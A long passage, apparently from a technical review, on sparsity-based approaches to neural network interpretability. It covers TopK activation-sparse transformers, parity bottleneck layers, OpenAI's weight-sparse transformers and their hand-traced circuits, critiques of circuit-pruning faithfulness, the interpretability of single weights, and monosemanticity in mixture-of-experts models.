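so that at most K neurons per layer are active on a token and the rest are exactly zero. Later layers cannot recover anything from the silent neurons, because zero stays zero however much a normalisation scales it. The name is easy to confuse with the Sparse Transformer that Child and colleagues introduced in 2019. In that model each token attends to only some of the other tokens, which saves computation, and nothing limits how many MLP neurons fire. The 2026 model has ordinary attention.

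The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They combined seven MLP widths, from M = 1 to M = 64 times the width of the residual stream, with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Strict limits tend to leave some neurons dead, meaning they never fire, because training doesn't improve a neuron that never makes the top K. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers therefore gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. Even so, 22.9% of the neurons were dead at M = 64 and K = 8. They chose M = 32 and K = 8 for their main model, in which 3.5% were dead. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight, or about 0.1%, fire on a token.

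This model scored 0.866 on automated interpretability, well above dense models with the same loss or the same width. The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept in each. One fires on verbs of planning, such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another on the word "lesson" when a character learns one, and a third on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising.

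Even here, weak activations match the concept less clearly. At about half its maximum strength, the neuron for surprises fires on words such as "a" in "a giant, red mushroom", which still fits. At about a tenth, it fires on words such as "that" in a sentence about a tired prince and "It" in one about a foolish act. TopK ensures that the silent neurons carry no hidden information, but the active ones may still respond weakly to other things. One example isn't enough to establish how common this is, and scores that favour strong activations would tend not to reflect it.

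### Trading width for sparsity

The 35 models also show how much extra width a stricter limit requires. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss L with

L = c · M^α · K^β

and found c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015. Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as the layer gets wider or as more neurons may fire. Suppose K falls from 64 to 8 and the width rises from M₁ to M₂ to keep the loss the same. Then

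M₁^α · 64^β = M₂^α · 8^β

M₂/M₁ = (64/8)^(β/α) = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3

An eightfold cut in the number of active neurons therefore needs only about 2.3 times the width, though uncertainty in the exponents means the figure could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3. The fit is also loose. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the 0.044 rise in loss that the law predicts when K goes from 64 to 8 at this width.

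The factor of 2.3 applies to moving from one sparse model to a sparser one. The factor for moving from a dense model to a sparse one was larger, since the sparse model with M = 32 had about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4. The main model therefore needed eight times as many neurons as its dense equivalent, although it used far fewer of them on any one token.

### Small circuits with backups

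Circuits in the Sparse Transformer are small, with a median of 12 MLP neurons enough to keep 95% of the probability of a predicted word. Whether the model depends on those neurons is another matter, as four of the 16 prompts show:

| Prompt | Predicted word | Neurons that keep 95% of its probability | Share of its probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 90% |
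| She opened the book and started to | read | 10 | 60% |
| She felt very sad so her friend gave her a big warm | hug | 12 | 11% |
| The baby dropped her toy and started to | cry | 15 | 1% |

Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", but the model barely depends on them, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. An explanation based on the three would correctly describe what they can do but leave out much of how the model makes the prediction. In the last example, the model does depend on the circuit. The researchers did not run the same search on a dense model, so their results do not yet show that sparsity makes circuits smaller.

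The evidence for readable neurons is stronger, but it comes from 100 of the 40,960 neurons in a five-layer model trained only on children's stories. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the score would vary between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that most neurons specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. A model this small has little abstract reasoning or world knowledge to represent, so the experiment can't show whether neurons that represent these would be equally clear.

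### Testing other methods against known neurons

A model with readable neurons can also be used to test methods for untangling ordinary models, because the correct features are already known. In the test described earlier, a transcoder recovered the Sparse Transformer's neurons better than an SAE did, but it may have helped that the transcoder had nearly the same form as the layer it imitated. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the test also suited the SAE, because the layer's output is exactly the kind of sparse sum an SAE is designed to find. The SAE could have learned the correct directions, but it learned others that also reconstructed the output well. When the researchers limited both methods to four active units, so that neither matched the layer, the transcoder still had a higher average cosine similarity, at 0.661 compared with 0.378 for the SAE.

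Their explanation is that the SAE receives only the output, which many different sets of directions can reproduce. The transcoder has to predict the output from the layer's input, so it must also learn what makes each neuron fire. It learned this only partly, with an average similarity of 0.564 between its input weights and the true ones.

In the other experiment, the researchers went from readable neurons to mixed ones by training a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, and imitated the sparse layer fairly accurately, with a normalised error of 7.8%. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron with roughly 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron predicted four unrelated things: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the word "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".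 The weights were mixed too. A dense neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the weighted average of its associated sparse neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

However, the figure of 150 may be too high. The researchers measured association by which neurons are active together, and up to eight sparse neurons are active on each token. A dense neuron that copied only one sparse neuron would therefore seem to be associated with any others that often fire with that sparse neuron. The same problem affects their finding that sparse neurons which often fire together end up in the same dense neurons. The similarity of the weights is better evidence of mixing because it does not follow automatically from how they measured association.

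### Fixed directions in place of learned ones

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) applied activation sparsity to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the largest GPT-2. It left the MLP neurons dense. Instead, a bottleneck before each MLP rewrites the residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only that sum.

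Learning such a dictionary at every layer of a model with about 200 million parameters would have raised the total to between 1 and 3.4 billion, depending on dictionary size, and the graphics chip would have had to keep fetching the dictionaries from memory. The researchers avoid this by computing each direction from its feature's number instead of learning and storing it. They assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because training can determine what each one means.

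The computation uses parity. Each coordinate of a feature's direction has a fixed mask that selects some of the binary digits of the feature's number, and the coordinate's sign depends on whether the count of ones among those digits is even or odd. For example, feature 13 is 1101 in binary. If a mask selects the first three digits (1, 1 and 0), there are two ones, an even count, so the coordinate is +1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream. If another mask selects the first and third digits (1 and 0), there is a single one, so the coordinate is −1/√d. The masks are the same for all features, and for d = 2,048 they take up less than six kilobytes.

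The directions must also be nearly perpendicular. If two of them have different signs at Δ of the d coordinates, their overlap is

1 − 2Δ/d

which is zero when they differ at exactly half. Random masks would come close to this for most pairs. Mack and colleagues instead take their masks from an error-correcting code, a set of binary strings designed to differ from one another in many places. With these masks, they prove that no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.06 for d = 1,024. At that width the construction provides about a million directions.

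Scoring a million candidates for every token would still be slow, so the bottleneck searches in stages, an idea borrowed from mixture-of-experts models. It first scores a small set of features, many of them plain coordinates of the residual stream, and keeps the best. It then scores only the "children" of those features, which it finds by flipping fixed sets of binary digits in the parent features' numbers. In early versions, up to 90% of features died during training. Judging each feature's score against its own usual range fixed this by giving rare features a fair chance of selection.

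They trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with dense models of the same size and similar loss. The sparse models needed roughly seven to nine times as much text to reach that loss. The comparison of readability is mixed:

- People who want to change a model's answer can edit its features. On three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, it took fewer edits to do so in the sparse models than with SAEs trained on the dense ones.
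- Steering towards a concept was more effective, with a peak score of about 0.23 against 0.18, and damaged the fluency of the text less.
- The features had almost no absorption, a fault in which a specific unit replaces a general one, so that a unit for words beginning with S stays silent on "snake". The search may partly guarantee this, because a child can only be active if its parent is.
- Automated interpretability scores were lower than those of both types of SAE in the comparison.

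The last result is awkward for a design meant to be readable, though SAE scores are a doubtful standard, since SAEs can score well with nearly random directions. The design does guarantee that an MLP can act only on what is in the sparse code, and an SAE provides no such guarantee about the model it describes. But this doesn't ensure that each feature has a clear meaning, and a concept could still be a combination of several active features. The researchers found that positive and negative activations of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they counted them as two features in their tests. The MLP after the bottleneck is also an ordinary dense one, so a person may be able to read its input but not follow its computation. The attention layers have no bottlenecks. When the researchers added bottlenecks before them, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret.

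## Does removing most connections make a model's circuits readable?

Limiting how many neurons fire can make each neuron easier to describe, but it leaves the connections between neurons dense. In the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, each neuron still reads from all 256 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all 256. Explaining why a neuron fired would require adding up hundreds of small contributions. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections by setting most weights to exactly zero.

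In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights must be zero. This constraint gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in a dense model, because rotating the stream would fill the weight matrices with nonzero values. Training therefore favors keeping a concept in one residual channel instead of spreading it over many. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that units interact sparsely and without interference weights, which are connections that exist only because unrelated features share neurons.

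### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models have roughly the architecture of GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learned from Python code that two OpenAI models had generated: 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Each training step has two parts:

1. The standard optimiser, AdamW, updates every weight.
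2. In each matrix, a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values survive, and all the others become zero.

If a matrix held only the weights 0.90, −0.40, 0.15 and 0.02 and could keep half of them, the last two would become zero. A removed weight starts each step at zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

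Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. This sparsity also applies to biases and token embeddings. The researchers keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron to avoid dead neurons. They also limit activations, though far less strictly than Korznikov and colleagues. In most places in the model, they keep the largest quarter of activations and set the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

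The model has one deliberately dense component, a table with a score for every pair of successive tokens, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token usually follows which. The table is large but easy to read because each entry has an obvious meaning.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quote. In another, it chooses between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

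Their circuits consist of very small parts. A node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm gives each node i a mask mᵢ, which is either 1 or 0, and replaces the node's activation xᵢ with

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training text. A node with a mask of 1 works normally, and a node with a mask of 0 stays at its average. The algorithm adjusts the masks to minimise

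task loss + c · Σ mᵢ

where the constant c sets the price of keeping a node. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so each mask depends on a hidden number τᵢ and equals 1 when τᵢ is positive. When the algorithm computes gradients, it treats the jump as a smooth S-shaped curve. Every example and every token of a task share the same masks, so the circuit has to work for the whole task and not just for one sentence.

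Two further steps affect the results. For every combination of model and task, the researchers ran the search 256 times with different settings, because early attempts gave poor circuits. They also fitted a scale and a shift to the pruned model's final scores, and wrote that it was unclear whether this was justified in general.

At any given task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. But the main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models by construction. A dense model has 100 edges between ten residual channels and ten neurons, while a sparse model lacks most of them. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but the ratio doesn't show that the sparse model needs 16 times fewer nodes.

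It is also unclear how tangled dense models are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for describing computation as SAE units, and traces circuits directly in those neurons. The paper compares neurons with SAEs, not with weight-sparse models, so it does not contradict the 16-fold difference, but it makes an ordinary model's neurons a more serious competitor to weight-sparse models.

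### More neurons with the same number of connections

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same can improve both, because there are more possible connections among which to place those weights and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar for activation sparsity, where extra width made up for a stricter limit on the number of nonzero activations.

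Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a better model is not necessarily easier to read, even under the same constraint. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one.

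### How one circuit closes a string

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest one closes a string in Python. The opening parenthesis and quote form one token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to predict the matching `")` or `')` at the end.

The circuit depends on an attention head. For each token, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. Each number in these lists is an attention channel.

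Using the account in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) together with the paper, the computation has four steps:

1. The token `("` activates one residual channel, and `('` activates another.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of quote. A second neuron has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. The final token always has the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and largely ignores the text in between.
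4. The head copies the quote's type to the final token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

Suppose the query is 2 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The quote then receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 20), or 99.9%, of the attention. If the head attended equally to all 21 tokens, the quote's type would reach the end at 1/21 of its strength.

Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges. The following breakdown is a reconstruction that matches these totals and their description of the parts:

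| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two residual channels with the opening token, as the MLP reads them | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron that detects a quote | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron for the type of quote | 1 | 2 |
| Two residual channels that receive the neurons' outputs | 2 | 2 |
| The same two channels, as the attention head reads them | 2 | 0 |
| Query channel, constant | 1 | 0 |
| Key channel | 1 | 1 |
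| Value channel | 1 | 1 |
| Residual channel that receives the head's output | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. With so few edges, a person might be able to find the circuit by following them, without first choosing a task.

The researchers also ran some checks beyond the task. Across all the training text, the residual channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as a good example and say others are less clear. They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Replacing it with a fixed number on all text raised the loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for most of the query's contribution.

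### A prediction about long lists

In a second task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that does this with an average. The opening bracket activates three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to detect the bracket. The attention head it belongs to attends about equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. If b of the n tokens are opening brackets, the output is proportional to

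b / n

and the model uses it as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a decision. Its query grows with the depth, and it has an attention sink, a learned term that lets a head attend to almost nothing. When the depth is low, the sink absorbs the attention. When the depth is high enough, the head attends to real tokens and raises the score of the double bracket.

A circuit that divides the number of opening brackets by the length of the text should make predictable mistakes. With 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10. With 40 tokens, two opening brackets also give 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a short flat one. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list should make the circuit treat the list as nested.

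The full, unpruned model made both mistakes. On long nested lists, it wrongly predicted a single bracket, and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that encodes nesting depth. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

This is better evidence for the circuit than an ablation, because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour on inputs that they had not used to find it. Dense models may also average over the text, but long lists could be difficult for them for other reasons, and the researchers did not trace the corresponding mechanism in a dense model. The same tokens are hard to predict for both sparse and dense models, whose losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds.

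The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its description. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description omits 59 other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. The researchers removed several redundant parts by hand and strengthened two others to compensate. The removed parts included an attention layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal. This layer was mostly but not entirely redundant, since the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.0007 when they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the original signal, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution.

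Their third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward. The researchers present this as a partial explanation because some of the nodes involved are not clear on their own. They report that circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than dense models do.

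### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit still does the task when every other node is fixed at its average activation, and performance collapses when only the circuit's nodes are fixed this way. They acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test from Redwood Research in which researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable.

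Part of the reason is that many nodes have more than two meaningful values. The depth channel, for example, has separate levels for no list, a flat list and a nested list. To find out how many nodes are like this, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others. In early experiments, the test was also much harder to pass when nodes outside the circuit could take values from any other text than when they were fixed at their averages.

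The researchers nevertheless argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for an arbitrary ablation, but a pruning algorithm searches thousands of nodes for a combination that gives the right answer, so it can find the rare cases where removal helps. For example, it might remove nodes that matter but cancel each other out.

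In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such problems by training weight-sparse models on short stories and pruning them on three tasks. The first was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The second was completing sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun that refers to Leo. The third was choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the pronoun results can't be due only to sparse models having fewer edges.

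The circuits also looked readable, but four tests suggested that they did not match what the models were doing.

In the first test, Drori pruned the model for a nonsense task that required the word "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do something else. Some of the behaviour was already available, since the model represents the gender of names, and the larger circuit suggests that real behaviour is easier to extract. But a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model uses that circuit.

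Drori then compared attention patterns. In the full model, the head behind the pronoun task attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels were active almost only on names. It therefore shows what information the head moves, but not how the model finds that information. Ablating everything outside the circuit, or ablating the circuit itself, could easily fail to reveal this gap, since the circuit works without the attention pattern and removing its value channels from the full model would probably ruin the prediction.

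A third comparison was between the activations of single nodes in the pruned and full models. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Labels based on these nodes' activity in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the full model.

The last test was whether the circuits generalise like the full model. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. On these sentences, the model can get the right answer by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first person or the one that doesn't match the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must have relied largely on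 the first person. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. Pruning the same model on the same training examples could therefore give opposite explanations, depending on the random seed.

One cause may be the normalisation before the model's output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If 20 nodes each add 0.1 in favour of the right word, a circuit that keeps two of them adds 0.2 instead of 2. But pruning also shrinks the rest of the stream, so the normalisation magnifies what is left, and the weak signal may be enough. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits with the same loss became much larger. These circuits generalised better in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with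 1,024, so the normalisation doesn't fully explain the problem. The scale and shift that Gao and colleagues fitted to their final scores could also partly compensate for a pruned circuit's weak signal.

Drori's setup differed from OpenAI's, which limits the criticism. Drori set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas the OpenAI team replaced them with their average values. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, though they led to circuits of about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. The models, training text and tasks also differed. The results therefore show that this kind of pruning can mislead, but not that any particular OpenAI circuit is wrong. Drori also says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising.

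The three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand have better support than the rest. The string circuit includes the query and key that Drori's example lacked, and the bracket circuit predicted new errors in the full model. The 16-fold difference is less secure because it comes from automatic pruning on all 20 tasks, and we don't yet know whether it would remain under a pruning method that enforces faithfulness. One such method would require the circuit to work while the nodes outside it are turned on and off, either at random or in the worst combination an adversary could choose. The adversary would have to use one combination for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in each example and break correct circuits.

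### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning requires a task, and a weight may have a different role in another one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They tested MLP weights in four models:

- the weight-sparse Python model from OpenAI, with about 99% of its weights at zero;
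- Drori's weight-sparse story model, with about 98% at zero;
- a dense story model with the same architecture;
- the smallest Pythia model, which is dense and has 70 million parameters.

Drori's sparse model differs from OpenAI's in its output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for each token. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's model combines a dense head with a sparse core and loses less performance than a fully sparse model. The dense matrix adds many connections, but only at the last step, where a person can still look up which words a residual channel makes more likely.

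To explain a weight, the researchers set it to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each token. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that predicts from the nearby tokens whether the weight should matter. The researchers then tested whether each function picked out the tokens where zeroing the weight affected the model's predictions.

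Let A be the normal loss and B the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let B₁ be the loss when the weight works only where the description applies, and B₂ the loss when it works only where the description does not apply. Then

recovery = (B − B₁) / (B − A)

inverse = (B − B₂) / (B − A)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. One weight in the Python model matters on "import" and "from". Removing it raises the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it on just those words reverses the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else reverses none of it. A description that applies to a random 30% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.3 and an inverse of about 0.7, so it would score only 0.3. The researchers rejected any description that applied to more than half the tokens, to exclude those that are true almost everywhere. A weight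 counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75.

The strictest version of the test scored each chosen description on ten new samples of text and required the average to be reliably high:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, weight-sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, weight-sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
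| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently another version of the same work, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, consistent with the results on one new sample.

The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity. Reliable descriptions were about six times as common in the sparse one. They were more common still among high-impact weights, about a quarter of which passed in the sparse models. Scores were also more stable in the sparse models, where 85–90% of the variation reflected lasting differences between weights. In Pythia that share was 47%, and the choice of text determined much of the result. Using a different language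 model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the order of the four models.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters have an explanation, but they count the zeros as explained. A zero weight shows that two nodes are not directly connected, but it doesn't explain the weights that do the computing. By this measure, a model with more zeros would score higher even if nobody understood its remaining weights any better.

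The successful descriptions are mostly simple. Many check whether the current token belongs to a short list, and few depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Heap and colleagues found units of that kind even in untrained networks, so an untrained weight-sparse model would have been a useful control. But short Python functions can't capture a meaning such as "refers to a person", so some weights may have failed only because the descriptions were too limited. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early, which depends on earlier tokens. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens.

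Individual weights can also show distinctions that a neuron's overall activity doesn't. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights respond to different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits, though some weights affect the loss too little to be scored reliably. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has 86 nonzero inputs. The 20 strongest include some that raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", others that lower it on "thought" and "believed", and several that respond to punctuation. The other 66 had effects too small to measure. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does to the computation, so they can't replace a circuit.

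### Short connections and selective attention

Weight-sparse training puts no limit on which neurons may connect. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ · Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between two neurons, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A connection of length 2 costs as much as two connections of length 1 with the same weight. Training also swaps the positions of neurons within a layer when this shortens their connections, which changes the layout but not the function that the network computes. Neurons that work together tend to end up close together, so a person can see separate modules in a drawing of the network. Liu and colleagues showed this on small problems such as mathematical formulas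 and image classification. A visible module still needs an explanation, and proximity in the drawing may mean only that its neurons exchange a lot of information.

Other researchers limit attention instead of weights. An attention head in an ordinary transformer usually spreads its attention over many tokens, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Barez and colleagues describe SPARTAN, a model that predicts how objects in a scene will change. Its training penalises the number of nonzero entries in its attention patterns while requiring it to perform as well as a dense version. Draye and colleagues adapted the method to already trained language models. After further training, each head attended only to specific tokens, and performance stayed close to the original. When they traced computations using transcoders, fewer components connected one feature to the next, so the diagrams were easier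 to follow.

Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. However, the extra training may have rerouted information that the broader attention used to carry. A sparse attention pattern also shows only which tokens a head reads. In the string-closing circuit, it would show that the head attends to the opening quote, but not that the head copies the type of quote. The copying is visible only because so few weights connect the head's value channel to the rest of the model.

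## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models hold single concepts?

The Sparse Transformer and the weight-sparse transformers are small research models. Another kind of sparsity is already common in large models, because it saves computation. According to Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten highest-ranked models with a disclosed architecture on one leaderboard were all mixtures of experts. In these models, an MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

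y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. The weight is zero for experts that don't run.

Routing could separate concepts, because if recipes and tax law go to different experts, their features never have to share neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) describes an extreme case in which every combination of features that can occur together has its own expert, so no expert needs superposition. But with 100 features, five of them active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

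Real models have far fewer experts, and each expert is an ordinary dense MLP. Gao and colleagues therefore class mixtures as weight-dense. The sizes that Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, list for three open models show how many neurons are still in use on each token:

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts that run | Neurons per expert | Neurons per layer | Neurons in running experts |
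|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | 114,688 | 28,672 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 | 98,304 | 6,144 |

Thousands of neurons per layer can therefore fire on a token, compared with eight in the Sparse Transformer.

### Routing for balance

Training also gives the router a goal that has nothing to do with concepts. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the others would learn little, so developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss:

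α · Σ fᵢpᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, pᵢ is the router's average score for it, and α sets the strength. With four experts, the sum is 1 if one expert gets everything and 0.25 if all four get equal shares.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the load-balancing term sends tokens to experts that don't suit them. The experts then learn from similar tokens and become more alike, which gives the router less basis for choosing between them. The researchers added two terms during later training. One pushes apart the outputs of experts that run on the same token, and the other rewards more varied routing scores. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, the load stayed balanced, and performance improved. Experts can therefore specialise while the load stays balanced, though the usual training does little to achieve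 both.

Korznikov and colleagues cite this work for the claim that the active units of mixture models remain polysemantic. The work supports the claim only weakly, because its argument is about experts that receive overlapping tokens, not about what individual neurons respond to.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

Chaudhari and colleagues tested how splitting a network into experts affects superposition, using the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. A dense network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them on each input. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as experts were added.

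The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features. There is also a possible problem with the measure:

features per dimension = (1/k) · Σ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is roughly the number of features in expert e, m is its number of dimensions, and k is the number of experts that run. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives an average. The routing weights add up to 1, so dividing them by k would make the result five times too low for the mixture that runs five experts.

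In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixtures of ten experts each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature that was free of superposition. That number fell to 335 when the router started out with particular features assigned to each expert, so a designer may be able to influence which concepts an expert stores with little interference. These features need not line up with single neurons.

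### Neurons in large open models

Herbst and colleagues looked for single neurons that detect a concept in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models. They used 58 concepts, such as verbs, comments in code and denominators in LaTeX formulas. For each concept, they found the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on that neuron alone. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of detections that are correct).

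Neurons in mixture-of-experts models nearly always scored higher than neurons in dense models. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B, which activates a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

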